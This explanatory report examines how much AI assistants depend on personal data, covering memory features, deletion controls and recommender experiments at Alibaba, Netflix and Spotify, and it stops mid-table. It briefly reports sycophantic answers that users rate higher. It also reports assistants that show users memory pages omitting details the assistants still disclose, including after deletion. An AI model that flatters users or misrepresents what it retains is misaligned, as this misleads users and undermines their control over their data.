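# How Much AI Assistants Depend on Personal Data to Be Useful

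## Kinds of personal data an assistant uses, and how their value is measured

An AI assistant is a program that answers requests in ordinary language and, increasingly, carries out tasks such as shopping, booking or drafting email. ChatGPT (from OpenAI), Gemini (from Google) and Claude (from Anthropic) are among the most widely used. Each runs on a language model, software that produces text in response to a prompt. The prompt can include more than the user typed, such as notes from earlier conversations, an email or a guess about the user's tastes. These are all personal data, meaning information about an identifiable user that the user stated or the system recorded or inferred. Personalisation is any change that personal data causes in the output.

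AI companies say that personalisation makes their assistants better. In an April 2025 update to *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), OpenAI wrote, "The more you use ChatGPT, the more useful it becomes." Google's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (Woodward, 2026) says that the best assistants know both the world and the user. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* (August 2026) promises that Claude starts from what it already knows about its user.

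*A Durable Synthesis of You* (Gaertner, 2026) traces how OpenAI's claims about memory grew. In February 2024, the company offered memory as a way to avoid repeating information. By April 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, was writing of systems that "get to know you over your life". Avoiding repetition is a convenience, since the user could get the same answer by typing the facts again. Getting to know someone should mean that a long history yields answers that a few typed sentences could not. Evidence of the convenience is easy to produce and can be mistaken for evidence of this second benefit.

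Which personal data makes an assistant useful matters for both privacy and competition. If most of the gain comes from a sentence the user can supply when it is relevant, a company has a weak case for keeping years of conversation, which contain sensitive information. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 memories from the ChatGPT accounts of people who donated their data. About 28% contained personal data as European law defines it, and 7% fell into its specially protected categories, most often health. These shares are rough, because a language model did the labelling and agreed with human annotators about 74% of the time. *I Spoke With Sam Altman* (Kantrowitz, 2025) describes memory as OpenAI's moat, because users who have invested their history in one assistant find it hard to leave. That holds only if the history is what makes the assistant good,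 since a user can move a page of facts to a rival in a minute.

### The kinds of data

An assistant can use six kinds of data to suggest a dinner, and they differ in how much the company must store about the user.

| Kind of data | Example for a dinner request | What the company must keep about this user |
|---|---|---|
| The current request | "Dinner for four near the station" | Nothing after the answer |
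| Files or mail opened for one task | The email confirming a hotel booking | Nothing after the answer |
| A profile the user writes | "Vegetarian, modest budget, hates noise" | One short text |
| Memory drawn from past chats | "User is going to Singapore in July" | Saved facts or summaries, often the chats as well |
| Logs of behaviour | Links opened, hours of use, type of phone | A continuing record |
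| Data pooled from other users | What other people chose after similar requests | Nothing |

In products, these kinds of data overlap. In *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier*, the programmer Willison (2025) describes getting ChatGPT to print the summary it held about him in May 2025. The summary included his fondness for pelicans, the kind of detail one might expect in a memory. It also included log data, namely the age of his account in weeks, the average length of his messages, his phone's operating system and a count of how many recent messages showed "good interaction quality". Pooled data overlaps with the other kinds too, because OpenAI may train its models on a personal account's chats and memories unless the user turns that setting off. Any improvement then reaches people who contributed no data.

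### How a memory feature works

Talking to an assistant almost never changes the underlying model. Loomba and Leong (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat*, explain that the model's parameters, the numbers set during training, stay the same while the application keeps notes and gives them back to the model. The application extracts the notes, stores them, retrieves them, and inserts them into the model's input.

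Extraction decides what becomes a note. In the version of ChatGPT that Dash and colleagues studied, the model could call a tool mid-conversation to write a note. It did so for roughly one message in eleven, counting only conversations that produced at least one note. Users had asked for the note in 4% of cases. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reports nearly the same share, 4.6% of 7,051 memory updates. When a language model graded the notes against the user's full history, it rated 77% as stated outright or paraphrased, 14% as reasonable inferences and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. One user typed "Give me bands like Nirvana", and the note read "User likes Nirvana", which is probably true but is not something the user said.

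OpenAI has since moved much of this work out of the conversation. Its *Dreaming*, from June 2026, describes a background process that reviews many past chats and keeps rewriting a summary, so that a trip to Singapore planned for July is listed as past once the month is over. Claude's software instead saves separate topics during the chat, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*.

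Assistants usually keep the notes in searchable storage attached to the account, much like any customer database, and separate from the chats they came from.

Retrieval is harder, because a person's record soon becomes too large for a model to read at once. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 can read a million tokens (word fragments) at once, and that one person's mail and photos often exceed that by orders of magnitude. Google's software therefore searches the user's apps and gives the model the most relevant pieces that fit. In 2025, ChatGPT seems to have skipped this selection and put the whole summary into every new chat, according to Willison, who cites another researcher's investigation. Willison noticed the effect when he asked for a picture of his dog in a pelican costume and the image included a sign for his home town. OpenAI's current help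 page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, states that the system looks for personal context only when it is likely to improve the response.

In the last step, insertion, the software puts the retrieved text into the prompt next to the request, and the model writes its answer using both. A page the user wrote and a page the system compiled reach the model in the same way, so researchers can swap one for the other and compare the answers.

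### Using, accessing and keeping

A company has access to data when its system can read it. It uses the data when some of it goes into the prompt for a particular answer. It keeps the data when a copy remains afterwards. A user can agree to any of these without the others, though people tend to treat them as one thing when they argue about assistants.

Woodward's own example shows the difference between access, use and keeping. At a tyre shop, he asked Gemini for his licence plate number, and it read the number from a picture in his photo library. Gemini had access to the whole library but used seven characters from it in one answer. Google already stored the photo, so the open question is what else it keeps and trains on. Woodward mentions prompts and responses, with personal details filtered or obscured first. Venkatachary's longer list includes summaries, excerpts and inferences that helped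 to produce an answer. A passage from an email can therefore be used in training even if the mailbox as a whole is not.

Each kind of data has its own controls. Disconnecting an app ends ChatGPT's access to it but keeps old chats that used the app's data. Turning off memory stops ChatGPT from using it for personalisation but doesn't delete the chats. In both ChatGPT and Claude, deleting a chat may not delete a memory made from it.

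Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026), in *FORGETMENOT*, tested how well these controls work. They invented users with 83 personal attributes each, chatted as those users with five assistants in June and July 2026, and then questioned the assistants. When questioned directly, the assistants disclosed, on average, 21 percentage points more of the attributes than their memory pages displayed. The gap was 31 points for ChatGPT and zero for Claude, while the memory pages of Gemini and Copilot (Microsoft's assistant) displayed nothing. After the researchers had deleted everything, ChatGPT still disclosed the right details at a rate of about 27% under direct questioning, against less than 1% for Claude and Gemini. Some of that could be guesswork, though the researchers chose uncommon values to make lucky guesses unlikely. This matters for measuring what memory adds, because an account with its memory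 wiped may still contain personal data.

### Measuring what the data adds

The marginal gain from one kind of data is the difference in a measured outcome between a baseline version of the assistant without that data and a version with it, with everything else held fixed. The gain applies only to that baseline.

To compare gains across studies that use different scales, researchers convert them to an effect size. The usual one is

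*d* = (mean with the data − mean without it) / standard deviation

where the standard deviation describes how widely individual scores spread. By convention 0.2 is small and 0.8 large. If scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.2 means that a random person from the group with the data outscores a random person from the other group about 56% of the time; at 0.8 the figure is 71%.

*Memory Matters, but Retrieval Is Not Enough* (Waseem, Shuvo and colleagues, 2026) followed this procedure with three models and 40 shopping tasks. Each task had six steps, and later choices depended on earlier ones. The baseline model handled each step without any record of earlier steps. In the other conditions, one of three memory systems saved each question and answer and could return up to three records at the next step. An automated judge marked the steps. The best system raised the share of steps completed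 from 0.238 to 0.316, an effect size of 0.79. Runs with that system completed all six steps only 1.4% of the time, and baseline runs never did. The gain was 0.165 for GPT-5.5 and 0.072 for Claude Opus 4.8, and there was none for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

The 0.79 is a paired effect size, which divides the average gain by how much the gain varied from task to task. Dividing by the spread of scores across individual runs, roughly 0.2, gives about 0.4. Both figures are valid, but they should not be compared directly. The experiment also did not test the value of personal history, because every task began with an empty memory. The baseline model could not see even the previous step of its own task, which would have stayed visible in an ordinary chat.

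Baselines matter just as much in the companies' own numbers. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives OpenAI's results for the 2026 system. Factual recall rose from 67.9% to 82.8%, adherence to preferences from 55.3% to 71.3%, and accuracy as time passes from 52.2% to 75.1%. The baseline is the 2025 memory system, so these figures show that memory improved but not how much it helps compared with no memory. OpenAI also built its recall test from prompts that cannot be answered well without facts about the user, and nobody has published how common such prompts are in daily use. In OpenAI's showcase example, a user asks what to buy for underwater flash photography. ChatGPT without memory gives a generic checklist, and with memory it names the trigger that fits the user's camera and housing. To judge what memory adds, we would also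 need to see what ChatGPT answers without memory when the user types the names of the camera and housing, and the example doesn't include that.

The value of personal data can be measured by engagement (how much people use the assistant), satisfaction (how they rate it), accuracy (whether its answers are right) or task completion (whether the job got done). These measures can move in opposite directions. *Your Chatbot's Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026) reports an experiment in the journal *Science* in which people rated sycophantic answers, those that flatter or agree at the expense of accuracy, as higher in quality and were more willing to use the model again. A company that tracked only ratings and return visits would have recorded an improvement. Engagement can also understate quality, since a good answer may end the conversation.

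### One dinner request, four amounts of data

An assistant with no data about a user can still answer "Suggest a restaurant for tonight" with well-reviewed places, because the reviews come from other diners, but it needs to know the city. Many systems estimate the city from the network connection (Willison's summary included a guess at his country), so an experimenter has to decide whether the "no data" version includes location. If it doesn't, whatever data is added next will appear to help a lot.

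Now the user adds "I can't eat gluten." This rules out much of the list and prevents the worst mistake, a meal that makes the diner ill. Memory could have done the same. Loomba and Leong describe an assistant that retrieves an old note about a gluten allergy when the request doesn't mention one. Memory then saves the user from typing four words or, if they would have forgotten to mention the allergy, prevents an unsafe dinner. A test that omits the constraint from the no-memory version can't distinguish these two very different benefits.

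The next kind of data is a one-page profile with the user's neighbourhood, budget, two small children, favourite cuisines and dislike of loud rooms. It excludes few restaurants beyond those the gluten constraint already excluded. It helps the assistant rank the remaining places, but the benefit varies from person to person. Someone with common tastes and an average budget will get much the same list as before.

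Two years of chats contain most of what is on that page, scattered across conversations. They add details the user would not have thought to write down, such as a complaint last spring about a bistro, but also stale facts and wrong guesses. Google's example of a rich request is for restaurants near the hotel on an upcoming trip. The hotel's address and the arrival time come from a booking email or two, and only the record of past dinners requires a long history.

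As an invented example, the four answers might score 4 out of 10 with no data, 7 with the constraint, 8 with the profile and 8.2 with the chats. The chats then add 4.2 points compared with no data, but only 0.2 compared with the profile. If the user shared the chats before the profile, the profile would seem to add almost nothing.

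## Shopping and streaming with personal data removed: Alibaba, Netflix and Spotify

Online shops and streaming services used personal data to choose what to show people long before AI assistants did, and some have measured how much worse they do without it. The software that chooses is called a recommender system. To see what personal data adds, researchers compare its choices with a popularity baseline, a list of whatever sells or plays most. Making this list takes pooled data on what everybody buys or watches, but no information about the person looking at it.

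Studies at Alibaba, Netflix and Spotify found losses of 12% to 81% when popular items replaced personalized recommendations. Most of that range comes from differences in what the researchers measured and how good a substitute they used for the personal data.

### Alibaba: one day without personal data on the home page

On a summer day in 2019 with no sales promotion running, the Chinese shopping platform Alibaba stopped using personal data to pick the products on its home page for a random group of customers. *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce*, by Tianshu Sun and colleagues, is the main account of the experiment. *How Recommendation Affects Customer Search*, by Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), examines how the same 555,800 customers used the search box.

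Everyone in the test had opened the app and looked at the home page recommendations. For the control group, the algorithm combined data on products and sellers with the customer's demographics and past browsing, clicks and purchases, as usual. For the treatment group, the same algorithm ran without any data about the customer, so it relied on popularity. The researchers meant this to imitate the strictest privacy law a government might pass.

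The home page became much the same for everybody. CKGSB (2024), the Beijing business school where Sun now teaches, reports that the number of different products shown fell from 4 million to about 280,000, and that the top 1,000 filled 90% of the slots. Views of furniture and groceries, categories that include pillows, fruit bowls and garbage bags, rose more than fourfold, while views of clothing fell by 91%. Almost anyone might buy a garbage bag, but a given dress is the wrong size or style for most people who see it.

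Customers clicked on 4.5% of the products they saw when the algorithm had their data and on 1.1% when it did not. Sales through the home page fell by 81%. According to CKGSB, small and medium-sized sellers lost 90% of their home page sales and leading sellers lost 79%. USC Marshall's *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce* (2023), a summary from the business school where Sun worked at the time, describes large merchants as not significantly affected, which seems inconsistent with the 79% loss. Large sellers gained only relative to smaller ones. The summary reports that browsing and buying fell most among people new to the site, women and people in smaller cities, and CKGSB adds those with little money to spend.

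The USC summary also describes the result as an 81% decline in purchases among customers without personalisation, which sounds as if they had stopped buying. Yuan and colleagues give separate numbers for the home page and for search, and the last column below adds the two.

| Per customer on the day | Home page, control group | Change without personal data | Search, control group | Change without personal data | Change, both together |
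|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products seen | 116.9 | −33% | 120.1 | +7% | −13% |
| Clicks | 5.28 | −84% | 4.94 | +6% | −40% |
| Orders | 0.022 | −86% | 0.106 | +7% | −9% |
| Sales value | 1.36 | −81% | 9.11 | +6% | −5% |

The 81% covers only what people bought through the home page recommendations, which brought in about 13% of the sales value in the control group. Search sales made up the other 87% and grew when the home page got worse, replacing 53% of the value lost there. Across both, customers without personalisation spent about 5% less and placed about 9% fewer orders.

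The 5% fall in total sales value is uncertain because a few large purchases move the average a lot, and the standard error on the extra search sales is more than half the estimate. If the errors on the two routes are independent, the true change could be anywhere from a fall of about 11% to a rise of about 1%. The estimate for orders is more precise, with a plausible fall of between 7% and 11%. Neither total includes purchases that customers made by other routes through the app.

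The paper's standard errors imply an effect size (*d*) of about 0.06 for the 81% fall in home page sales. It is this small because on any one day nearly everyone buys nothing there and a few people spend a lot, so spending varies between customers by far more than the average amount spent. For clicks, which are far more common, *d* is about 0.6. When few people use a product on a given day, a large percentage change usually has a small effect size.

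Customers' search behaviour matters more for assistants than any of these totals. Yuan and colleagues identified the category each customer had clicked on most in the previous 30 days without buying. When that category disappeared from the home page, the customer viewed 10% more of its products through search. Customers did not search more when categories they had shown less interest in disappeared. People looking in their favourite category also typed slightly longer queries, such as "red T-shirt with flowers" instead of "red T-shirt", stating in words what the algorithm would otherwise have worked out from their record.

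The treatment group did not lose personalisation across the whole app, though, because search kept using whatever personal data it normally used. Yuan and colleagues mention in a footnote that when both search and the home page lose their data, the damage is substantially greater on the home page, since a search engine can still use the query.

The test also lasted only a day. Alibaba made no attempt to design a good home page for people whose data it couldn't use, which it would surely do if the law required it. Customers might have learned to search more, or might have drifted to another shop. Yuan and colleagues warn against stretching the results to a longer period for these reasons. And because the researchers compared everything with nothing, they can't tell how much of the loss a single fact, such as the customer's gender, would have repaired. (Tests that shorten a user's history,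 rather than deleting it, come closer to answering that.)

### Netflix: estimating what people would have watched

Netflix has a better substitute to compare with because it has used several generations of recommender. According to *What Lures Netflix Viewers?* (2026), an article from the Kellogg School of Management, the company offered $1 million in 2006 to the first team that could improve its recommendations by 10%. The winning team in 2009 had adapted a method called matrix factorisation.

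Matrix factorisation starts with a table that has a row for each viewer and a column for each title. Almost every cell is empty, because each viewer has watched only a small part of the catalogue. The method gives each viewer and each title a short list of numbers, chosen so that multiplying the lists together reproduces the filled cells. The same multiplication then predicts the empty ones. If the numbers stood for suspense and comedy, a viewer with 0.9 and 0.1 and a film with 0.8 and 0.3 would give a prediction of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75. In practice nobody labels the numbers, and the algorithm finds whatever patterns fit. Each viewer's list comes from that viewer's own record, so matrix factorisation uses personal data just as its successors do.

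In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026) estimated how much less people would watch if Netflix went back to this method or gave up personalisation. The estimates come from simulations, not a live experiment. The researchers used the viewing of about two million American users over 35 days in February and March 2025 to model how people choose among roughly 7,000 titles, then ran the model with different recommendations.

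In the model, each viewer each day either watches one title or watches nothing. (If somebody watched several, the researchers kept one at random.) The attraction of a title to a viewer on a given day is

attraction = *A* · *B* + *β* + *ε*

*B* is a list of numbers describing the title, which the model learns from what people choose, without labels such as genre or cast. *A* is a matching list for the viewer's tastes that day, estimated from everything they have watched so far. Multiplying the two gives how much the viewer likes the title, whether or not Netflix recommends it. *β* is the bonus from a recommendation. It depends on the title and on whether it appears in the large banner at the top of the home page, in the top 25 recommendations or in the top 100, and it is zero if the title appears in none of these. *ε* is random variation. The model converts the attractions of all the titles,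 along with the option of watching nothing, into probabilities, so a bonus for one title takes some viewing from other titles and some from time people would have spent away from Netflix.

It is hard to separate *A* · *B* from *β* because Netflix recommends thrillers to people who already like them, so when they watch one, it is unclear whether the recommendation had any effect. The researchers used the random variation that Netflix adds to some of its recommendations in order to learn. If two viewers have the same record, one may see a title near the top of the page while the other does not, and the difference in what they watch gives the effect of the recommendation.

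They then checked the model against a real experiment. Over five weeks, eight groups, each of about a million users, saw home pages with more of one category of title, such as television series, and less of others. The model had to predict where the displaced viewing went. For instance, if the titles shown less often lost 100 plays, 20 might go to one series and 10 to not watching at all. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with what happened and accounted for 73% of the variation.

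That is good evidence that the model predicts substitution accurately when the home page changes a little. The experiment's shifts were about as large as those in Netflix's routine tests, but replacing the whole recommender is a much larger change. The results below are therefore extrapolations, unlike the Alibaba figures, which were measured directly.

| Recommendations instead of the current system | Uses the viewer's own history to choose? | Chance of watching anything on a given day | Concentration of viewing on few titles |
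|---|---|---|---|
| Random titles | No | −16% | −2.5% |
| The most popular titles | No | −12% | +42.5% |
| Matrix factorisation | Yes | −4% | +37.5% |

The 12% loss, from using a popularity list, is the closest estimate here of the effect of dropping personal data. The 4% loss is the effect of keeping the data but using an older method, matrix factorisation. Matrix factorisation therefore recovers eight of the twelve points, and the other four come from ten years or more of better algorithms applied to broadly the same kind of record. The researchers used a plain, untuned version of matrix factorisation, so a carefully tuned one might have recovered more.

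On the other hand, Zielnicki and colleagues think their estimated losses are probably too small, because the bonus *β* reflects viewers' current trust in Netflix's recommendations, and that trust would fade if the recommendations got worse. The simulations also kept the "continue watching" row, which lets people resume a film or series. That row depends on personal data too, though only simple data such as which episode the viewer reached. A Netflix with no data about its viewers would lose the row, and the study doesn't estimate the effect of losing it.

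#### Selection, exposure and targeting

People to whom Netflix recommends a title are far more likely to watch it than average viewers who don't get the recommendation. Zielnicki and colleagues divide that difference into three parts. Selection is the part that would exist without any recommendation, because Netflix picks people who were already inclined to watch. Exposure is how much the recommendation would raise an average viewer's chance of watching. Targeting is how much more it raises that chance for the people Netflix picked.

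Selection accounts for 51.3% of the difference, targeting for 41.9% and exposure for 6.8%. For example, using round numbers, an average viewer might have a 1 in 1,000 chance of watching a certain film on a given day when Netflix doesn't recommend it. Exposure raises that to 3 in 1,000. A viewer whom Netflix would pick has a 16 in 1,000 chance without a recommendation and a 30 in 1,000 chance with one. Of the total increase of 29 in 1,000, selection accounts for 15 (16 minus 1), exposure for 2 (3 minus 1) and targeting for the remaining 12.

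Recommendations are therefore of little use unless the service knows whom to give them to. But more than half of the difference is viewing that the recommendation did not cause, and a company that credited its recommender with every play of a recommended title would be counting that viewing too. Part of the targeting effect also follows from an assumption in the model. The model gives a title the same bonus for every viewer, and the way it turns attractions into probabilities means that this bonus raises the chance of watching more for someone who is already inclined to watch. The researchers tested the predictions about displaced viewing against their experiment, but they don't report a similar test of how the model divides up the difference.

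Targeting helps moderately popular titles most. Big hits reach their audience without it, and the most obscure titles have too few potential fans for the system to find them reliably.

When the researchers rebuilt the model using only 1% of the two million users, its match with the experiment was nearly 60% worse. A version that used tags written by people, instead of descriptions of titles learned from viewing, did better until the sample reached about 30% of the users. Interpreting one viewer's history requires many other people's histories, so some of the apparent value of a personal record comes from the pooled data.

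### Spotify: podcasts for people who had never played one

*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment that Spotify ran from 18 April to 2 May 2019 on 852,937 paying users in seventeen countries who had never played or followed a podcast on the service. Each saw a row of ten podcasts called "Podcasts to Try", second from the top of the app's home screen. In the treatment group, a neural network picked the ten from the user's music listening and demographic details. In the control group, the row held the ten most popular podcasts among people of the same gender, age band and country.

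The control group's list already used three facts about each user, so the experiment measured the effect of adding the user's music listening history. The treatment group played 28.9% more podcasts per person, and 36.3% more of its members played at least one.

All of the increase came from people who would otherwise have played no podcasts. Holtz and colleagues estimated that users who would have tried a podcast under either list played about 0.08 fewer podcasts per person when the list was personalised. These results make sense because the row disappeared as soon as a user had played or followed anything.

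Individual listeners in the treatment group heard less variety. Among people who played at least one podcast, listening was spread 11.5% less evenly across Spotify's thirteen podcast categories than in the control group. Differences between listeners grew by 6%, because someone whose music suggested an interest in comedy was recommended comedy, while the popularity list gave everyone of the same age, sex and country a similar mixture.

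Podcast plays from the home screen rose by 56%. Plays that began elsewhere in the app, such as in search or the user's own library, rose by 10%, although nothing there had changed. Nearly all of these gains disappeared within weeks of the experiment ending. The researchers concluded that a company has to keep personalising to keep the gain, although how often Spotify showed podcasts on the home screen varied considerably over those months, which makes the comparison less reliable.

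### Why the losses differ

The results are easier to compare if they are all expressed as losses from removing data. A 28.9% gain from adding data is equivalent to a 22% loss from removing it, because 100 is 22% less than 128.9.

| Study | What replaced the personal data | Loss on the page that changed | Loss over a wider total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, Yuan and colleagues | The most popular products, with nothing known about the customer | 81% of sales value | About 5% of sales value and 9% of orders, home page and search together |
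| Netflix, Zielnicki and colleagues | The most popular titles, the same for everyone | No figure | 12% of the chance of watching anything that day |
| Spotify, Holtz and colleagues | The most popular podcasts for the user's gender, age and country | 36% of podcast plays | 22% of podcast plays, whole app |

Differences in customers' tastes seem to matter more than the size of the catalogue. Without personal data, choosing what to show on the home page is far harder at Alibaba, which has two billion listings, than at Netflix, which has 7,000 titles in the United States. Yet in total, customers lost no more at Alibaba than at Netflix. In the Alibaba data, the products that survived the loss of personal data were the ones nearly everybody buys. *How Do Product Recommendations Help Consumers Search?*, another field experiment in online retail, found that recommendations helped more in categories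 where customers' tastes varied more, and that shoppers used them in place of other search tools when they were available.

The other ways people could reach the product explain much more. Including search alone reduces Alibaba's loss from 81% to about 5%, and no change of recommender at Netflix made as big a difference. People who came to Alibaba wanting a coat could search for one. The Spotify users had never played a podcast, so few of them can have arrived with one in mind, and search could make up little of the loss. Searching on Alibaba increased when recommendations got worse, while Spotify users played more podcasts outside the home screen when recommendations improved.

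The results also depend on what each company measured. Alibaba's main figure is sales on one page, which can fall sharply while the shop does nearly as well as before. Spotify counted podcasts and did not report whether people listened to less music to make room for them. If they did, the change in total listening would be much smaller than 22%. Netflix used the broadest measure, whether a person watched anything on the service that day, however they found it. But this counts someone who watches a mediocre film because the good one never appeared the same as someone who watches the good one, so the 12% could miss a real loss of quality.

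The strength of the baseline is the easiest of these explanations to test, because the Netflix simulations keep the people, titles and measure the same. The loss is 16%, 12% or 4% depending on the replacement. Alibaba's baseline was the weakest of the three real substitutes. It couldn't use gender, though Yuan and colleagues observe that women buy most of the women's clothing, and clothing is one of the categories that disappeared from the page. Spotify's baseline could use gender, age and country. If Alibaba had let customers tick the departments that interested them, the home page might have kept a good share of its sales without any history, but the experiment had no such group.

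### Engagement as a measure of benefit

Companies want all of these outcomes to go up, but the outcomes don't measure whether users were better off, as the researchers mostly acknowledge. Holtz and colleagues leave user welfare to future research. Zielnicki and colleagues make no precise claim about what personalised recommendations are worth to users. They also have an interest in that value being high, because five of the six were Netflix employees with a financial stake in the company and the sixth was a paid contractor.

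Engagement is still a defensible measure. People who pay a monthly fee and keep watching presumably get something from it, and Zielnicki and colleagues cite research linking engagement and variety to satisfaction and to staying subscribed. On Alibaba, people clicked on a smaller share of products, which is fairly direct evidence that the page had become less relevant to them.

A recommendation can raise engagement by helping people find things they already wanted or turn out to like, or by getting them to take what is in front of them. The Netflix model combines both effects in the bonus *β*, so the researchers do not draw a conclusion about welfare. The Alibaba data contain a clear case of the second effect. When the home page filled up with groceries and furniture that customers had not asked for, customers also looked at 26% more products in those categories through search. They typed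 more general queries too, the sort people use when they have only a type of product in mind. Showing people the products had made them interested, with no personal data involved. If a bad recommender can do this, sales made through a good one must include some purchases that people would not have missed.

Clicks are an even weaker guide to how useful personalisation is. Without it, Alibaba's customers made 40% fewer clicks in total but placed only 9% fewer orders. They may have lost a lot of enjoyable browsing, or they may have gone straight to what they needed and spent less of their day in the app.

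Spotify's findings are similarly mixed. People who tried a podcast for the first time may have been glad they found it. But their listening was narrower, and the habit mostly faded once the recommendation row was gone, which suggests that the recommendations did not lead large numbers of people to something they enjoyed for long. Neither the Spotify paper nor the Netflix one reports asking users what they thought. The gap between use and benefit may be even wider with chat assistants, as the *Science* experiment on sycophancy suggests.

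### How far a chat assistant resembles these services

People usually start using a chat assistant by typing what they want, which makes it much more like Alibaba's search box than its home page. Alibaba's shoppers used search to make up for lost personalisation. Someone who asks for "a waterproof jacket for cycling, under £100" has already supplied most of what a purchase history could have hinted at. The assistant can also ask a question when the request is unclear, which none of the three recommenders could do. In this respect, the 81% is close to irrelevant to the companies' claims about memory. The 5% to 9% is a better starting place, although Alibaba's search kept its own personal data throughout.

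An AI assistant also has a stronger baseline. Even if it knows nothing about the user, it can read the request and use what its model learned from an enormous amount of other people's text, rather than showing everybody the same 1,000 products. The Netflix simulations suggest that personal data adds less when the alternative is good.

Some requests to an assistant do resemble a home page. "What should I watch tonight?" contains almost no information about the person asking, and the assistant may have a larger catalogue to choose from than Netflix does, since it isn't limited to one service. Unprompted suggestions are similar, because the user has no settled wish to type in. For these, the most relevant of the three results is Spotify's 29% gain over a list that already accounted for age, gender and country. Spotify also used records of one activity (music) to improve suggestions for another,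 which assistant companies hope to do too. But taste is only part of what people ask assistants about, and a history of someone's preferences has little bearing on how to fix a spreadsheet formula.

Of the features that resemble an assistant's memory, the studies provide the least evidence about the "continue watching" row. Much of the appeal of such memory is that users can resume a half-finished task, such as planning a trip or applying for a job, without explaining it again. Netflix's version needs only a very short history of what the viewer last watched and where they stopped. Zielnicki and colleagues kept the row in every simulation, so their losses of 4%, 12% and 16% are all for viewers who could still resume what they were watching.

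## How quickly the benefit of a longer history levels off

Netflix's "continue watching" row uses a very short viewing history, but recommending something new takes a longer one. To find out how much longer, researchers have kept the system fixed and varied only how much of one person's history it receives. In most of these tests, accuracy rises steeply with the first few items and then levels off.

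### How much of a viewing history a recommender can lose

European data protection law limits companies to the personal data necessary for a stated purpose. Leysen, Favier and Goethals (2025), in *What Data is Really Necessary?*, tried to measure how much data a recommender needs. For each user, they looked for the smallest part of the history that kept at least 99% of the performance the recommender reached with all of it. They scored a recommender higher when it ranked the titles a user would like nearer the top.

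The researchers tested two simple recommenders, EASE and ItemKNN, on public collections of Netflix ratings, MovieLens film ratings and song plays. Both use a table of how similar each pair of titles is, and rank new titles by adding up each one's similarity to everything in a person's history. The researchers built the table from other people's histories and kept it fixed during the test, so only the individual's own history varied.

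Their most effective search on strict targets started from the full history and repeatedly removed the title whose loss did the least damage, until any further removal would have broken the 99% limit. They report the result as a minimisation ratio, which is the total number of titles left across a group of users divided by the total at the start. If one person's history shrinks from 400 titles to 180 and another's from 50 to 39, the ratio is 219 / 450, or about 49%. A lower ratio means the recommender could do without more of the data.

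| Titles in the user's Netflix history | Share needed by EASE | Share needed by ItemKNN |
|---|---|---|
| Under 88 | 77.8% | 68.0% |
| 88 to 175 | 64.3% | 40.6% |
| 176 to 263 | 56.3% | 29.3% |
| 264 to 351 | 50.4% | 22.7% |
| 352 to 439 | 46.0% | 18.9% |

As histories get longer, the share of titles needed falls, but the number needed still rises. At the midpoint of each band, EASE needed about 85 titles from a history of 130 and about 180 from a history of 400. ItemKNN needed about 54 and 75, so its requirement was much closer to levelling off.

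Leysen and colleagues' plot of individual users also shows that some could lose far more titles than others with equally long histories. The researchers suspect that people with varied or unusual tastes need longer histories, but they did not test this.

These ratios describe chosen subsets. When the researchers kept titles at random instead, EASE needed about 95% of the history, whatever its length. Finding the small subset took more than 60,000 runs of the recommender for a typical user in the longest band. Because every search began with the complete history, a company could use this method to delete records it already holds, but not to decide what to avoid collecting.

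The result depends heavily on the choice of 99% as the threshold. Across all Netflix users, EASE could do without about half of the titles if it had to keep 98% of its performance, but only 1.5% of them if it had to keep 100%.

In *Recommendation Is a Dish Better Served Warm*, Gusak, Sukhorukov and Frolov (2025) tried to find how much data about a new user a recommender needs to be useful. They trained four recommenders and gave each a random sample of a user's past items, starting with one and adding more. Then they checked whether the user's next choice appeared in the top ten recommendations. The data covered films, beers, creative portfolios and beauty products.

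Across all the datasets, the estimated turning point was 6 to 12 items for the model that reads the history as a sequence and 4 to 10 for the other three. The average user in the film and beer data had more than 160 items. The method finds the turning point from the slope of the curve, so it marks roughly where the benefit rises quickly, and smaller gains continue beyond it. The group of users also changes along the curve, because only people with long histories are included in the averages for long histories.

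On data from a commercial advertising platform with 1.3 million items, a small language model's rankings improved steadily as it saw more of a user's history, up to the 20 interactions tested. *Reasoning to Rank* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) trained the model to pick the right item out of 20 candidates. For 100 test cases, the researchers showed it only the most recent interactions and gradually increased the number. They had cut every history to the latest 20 interactions, although more than 95% of the platform's users had more, so the experiment can't show whether longer histories would help further. A catalogue this large may well require more evidence about a person than a few thousand films do.

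### Predicting what a person would write

Assistants mostly produce text, so they need a different test. Researchers usually hide something a person wrote or chose and ask the model to reproduce it, with and without that person's earlier records in the prompt. The best-known set of such tasks is LaMP, published in 2024.

*Less Is Personal* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) used six LaMP tasks. In three, the model has to choose which of two papers an author cited, which of 15 tags a user gave a film, or how many stars a reviewer gave a product, judging from the text of the review. In the other three, it writes a headline for a news article, a title for a scientific abstract or a reworded tweet as that user would have written it. Every record in the prompt predates the answer the model has to predict.

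For the writing tasks, the score measures how much the output overlaps with what the user wrote. ROUGE-1 is based on the number of single words the two texts share, and ROUGE-L on the longest series of shared words in the same order. Both range from 0 to 1. Suppose a journalist wrote "Five ways to sleep better tonight" and the model wrote "Sleep better: five ways". All four of the model's words appear among the journalist's six, so ROUGE-1 is 0.8. The longest series in the same order is only two words, so ROUGE-L is 0.4.

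Overlap is a weak measure of the quality of the text, because a headline the journalist would have preferred to their own can score close to zero. The measure makes sense for drafting an email in someone's style, but it is a poor guide to how well an assistant answers a question.

Liu and colleagues varied how many past records a search tool put in the prompt, using the same nine-billion-parameter model (Qwen3.5-9B) throughout. The quality index below combines the scores from all six tasks.

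| Past records in the prompt | Quality index | Change per extra record | Answers worse than with no records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.15 | | |
| 1 | 97.56 | +1.41 | 13.2% |
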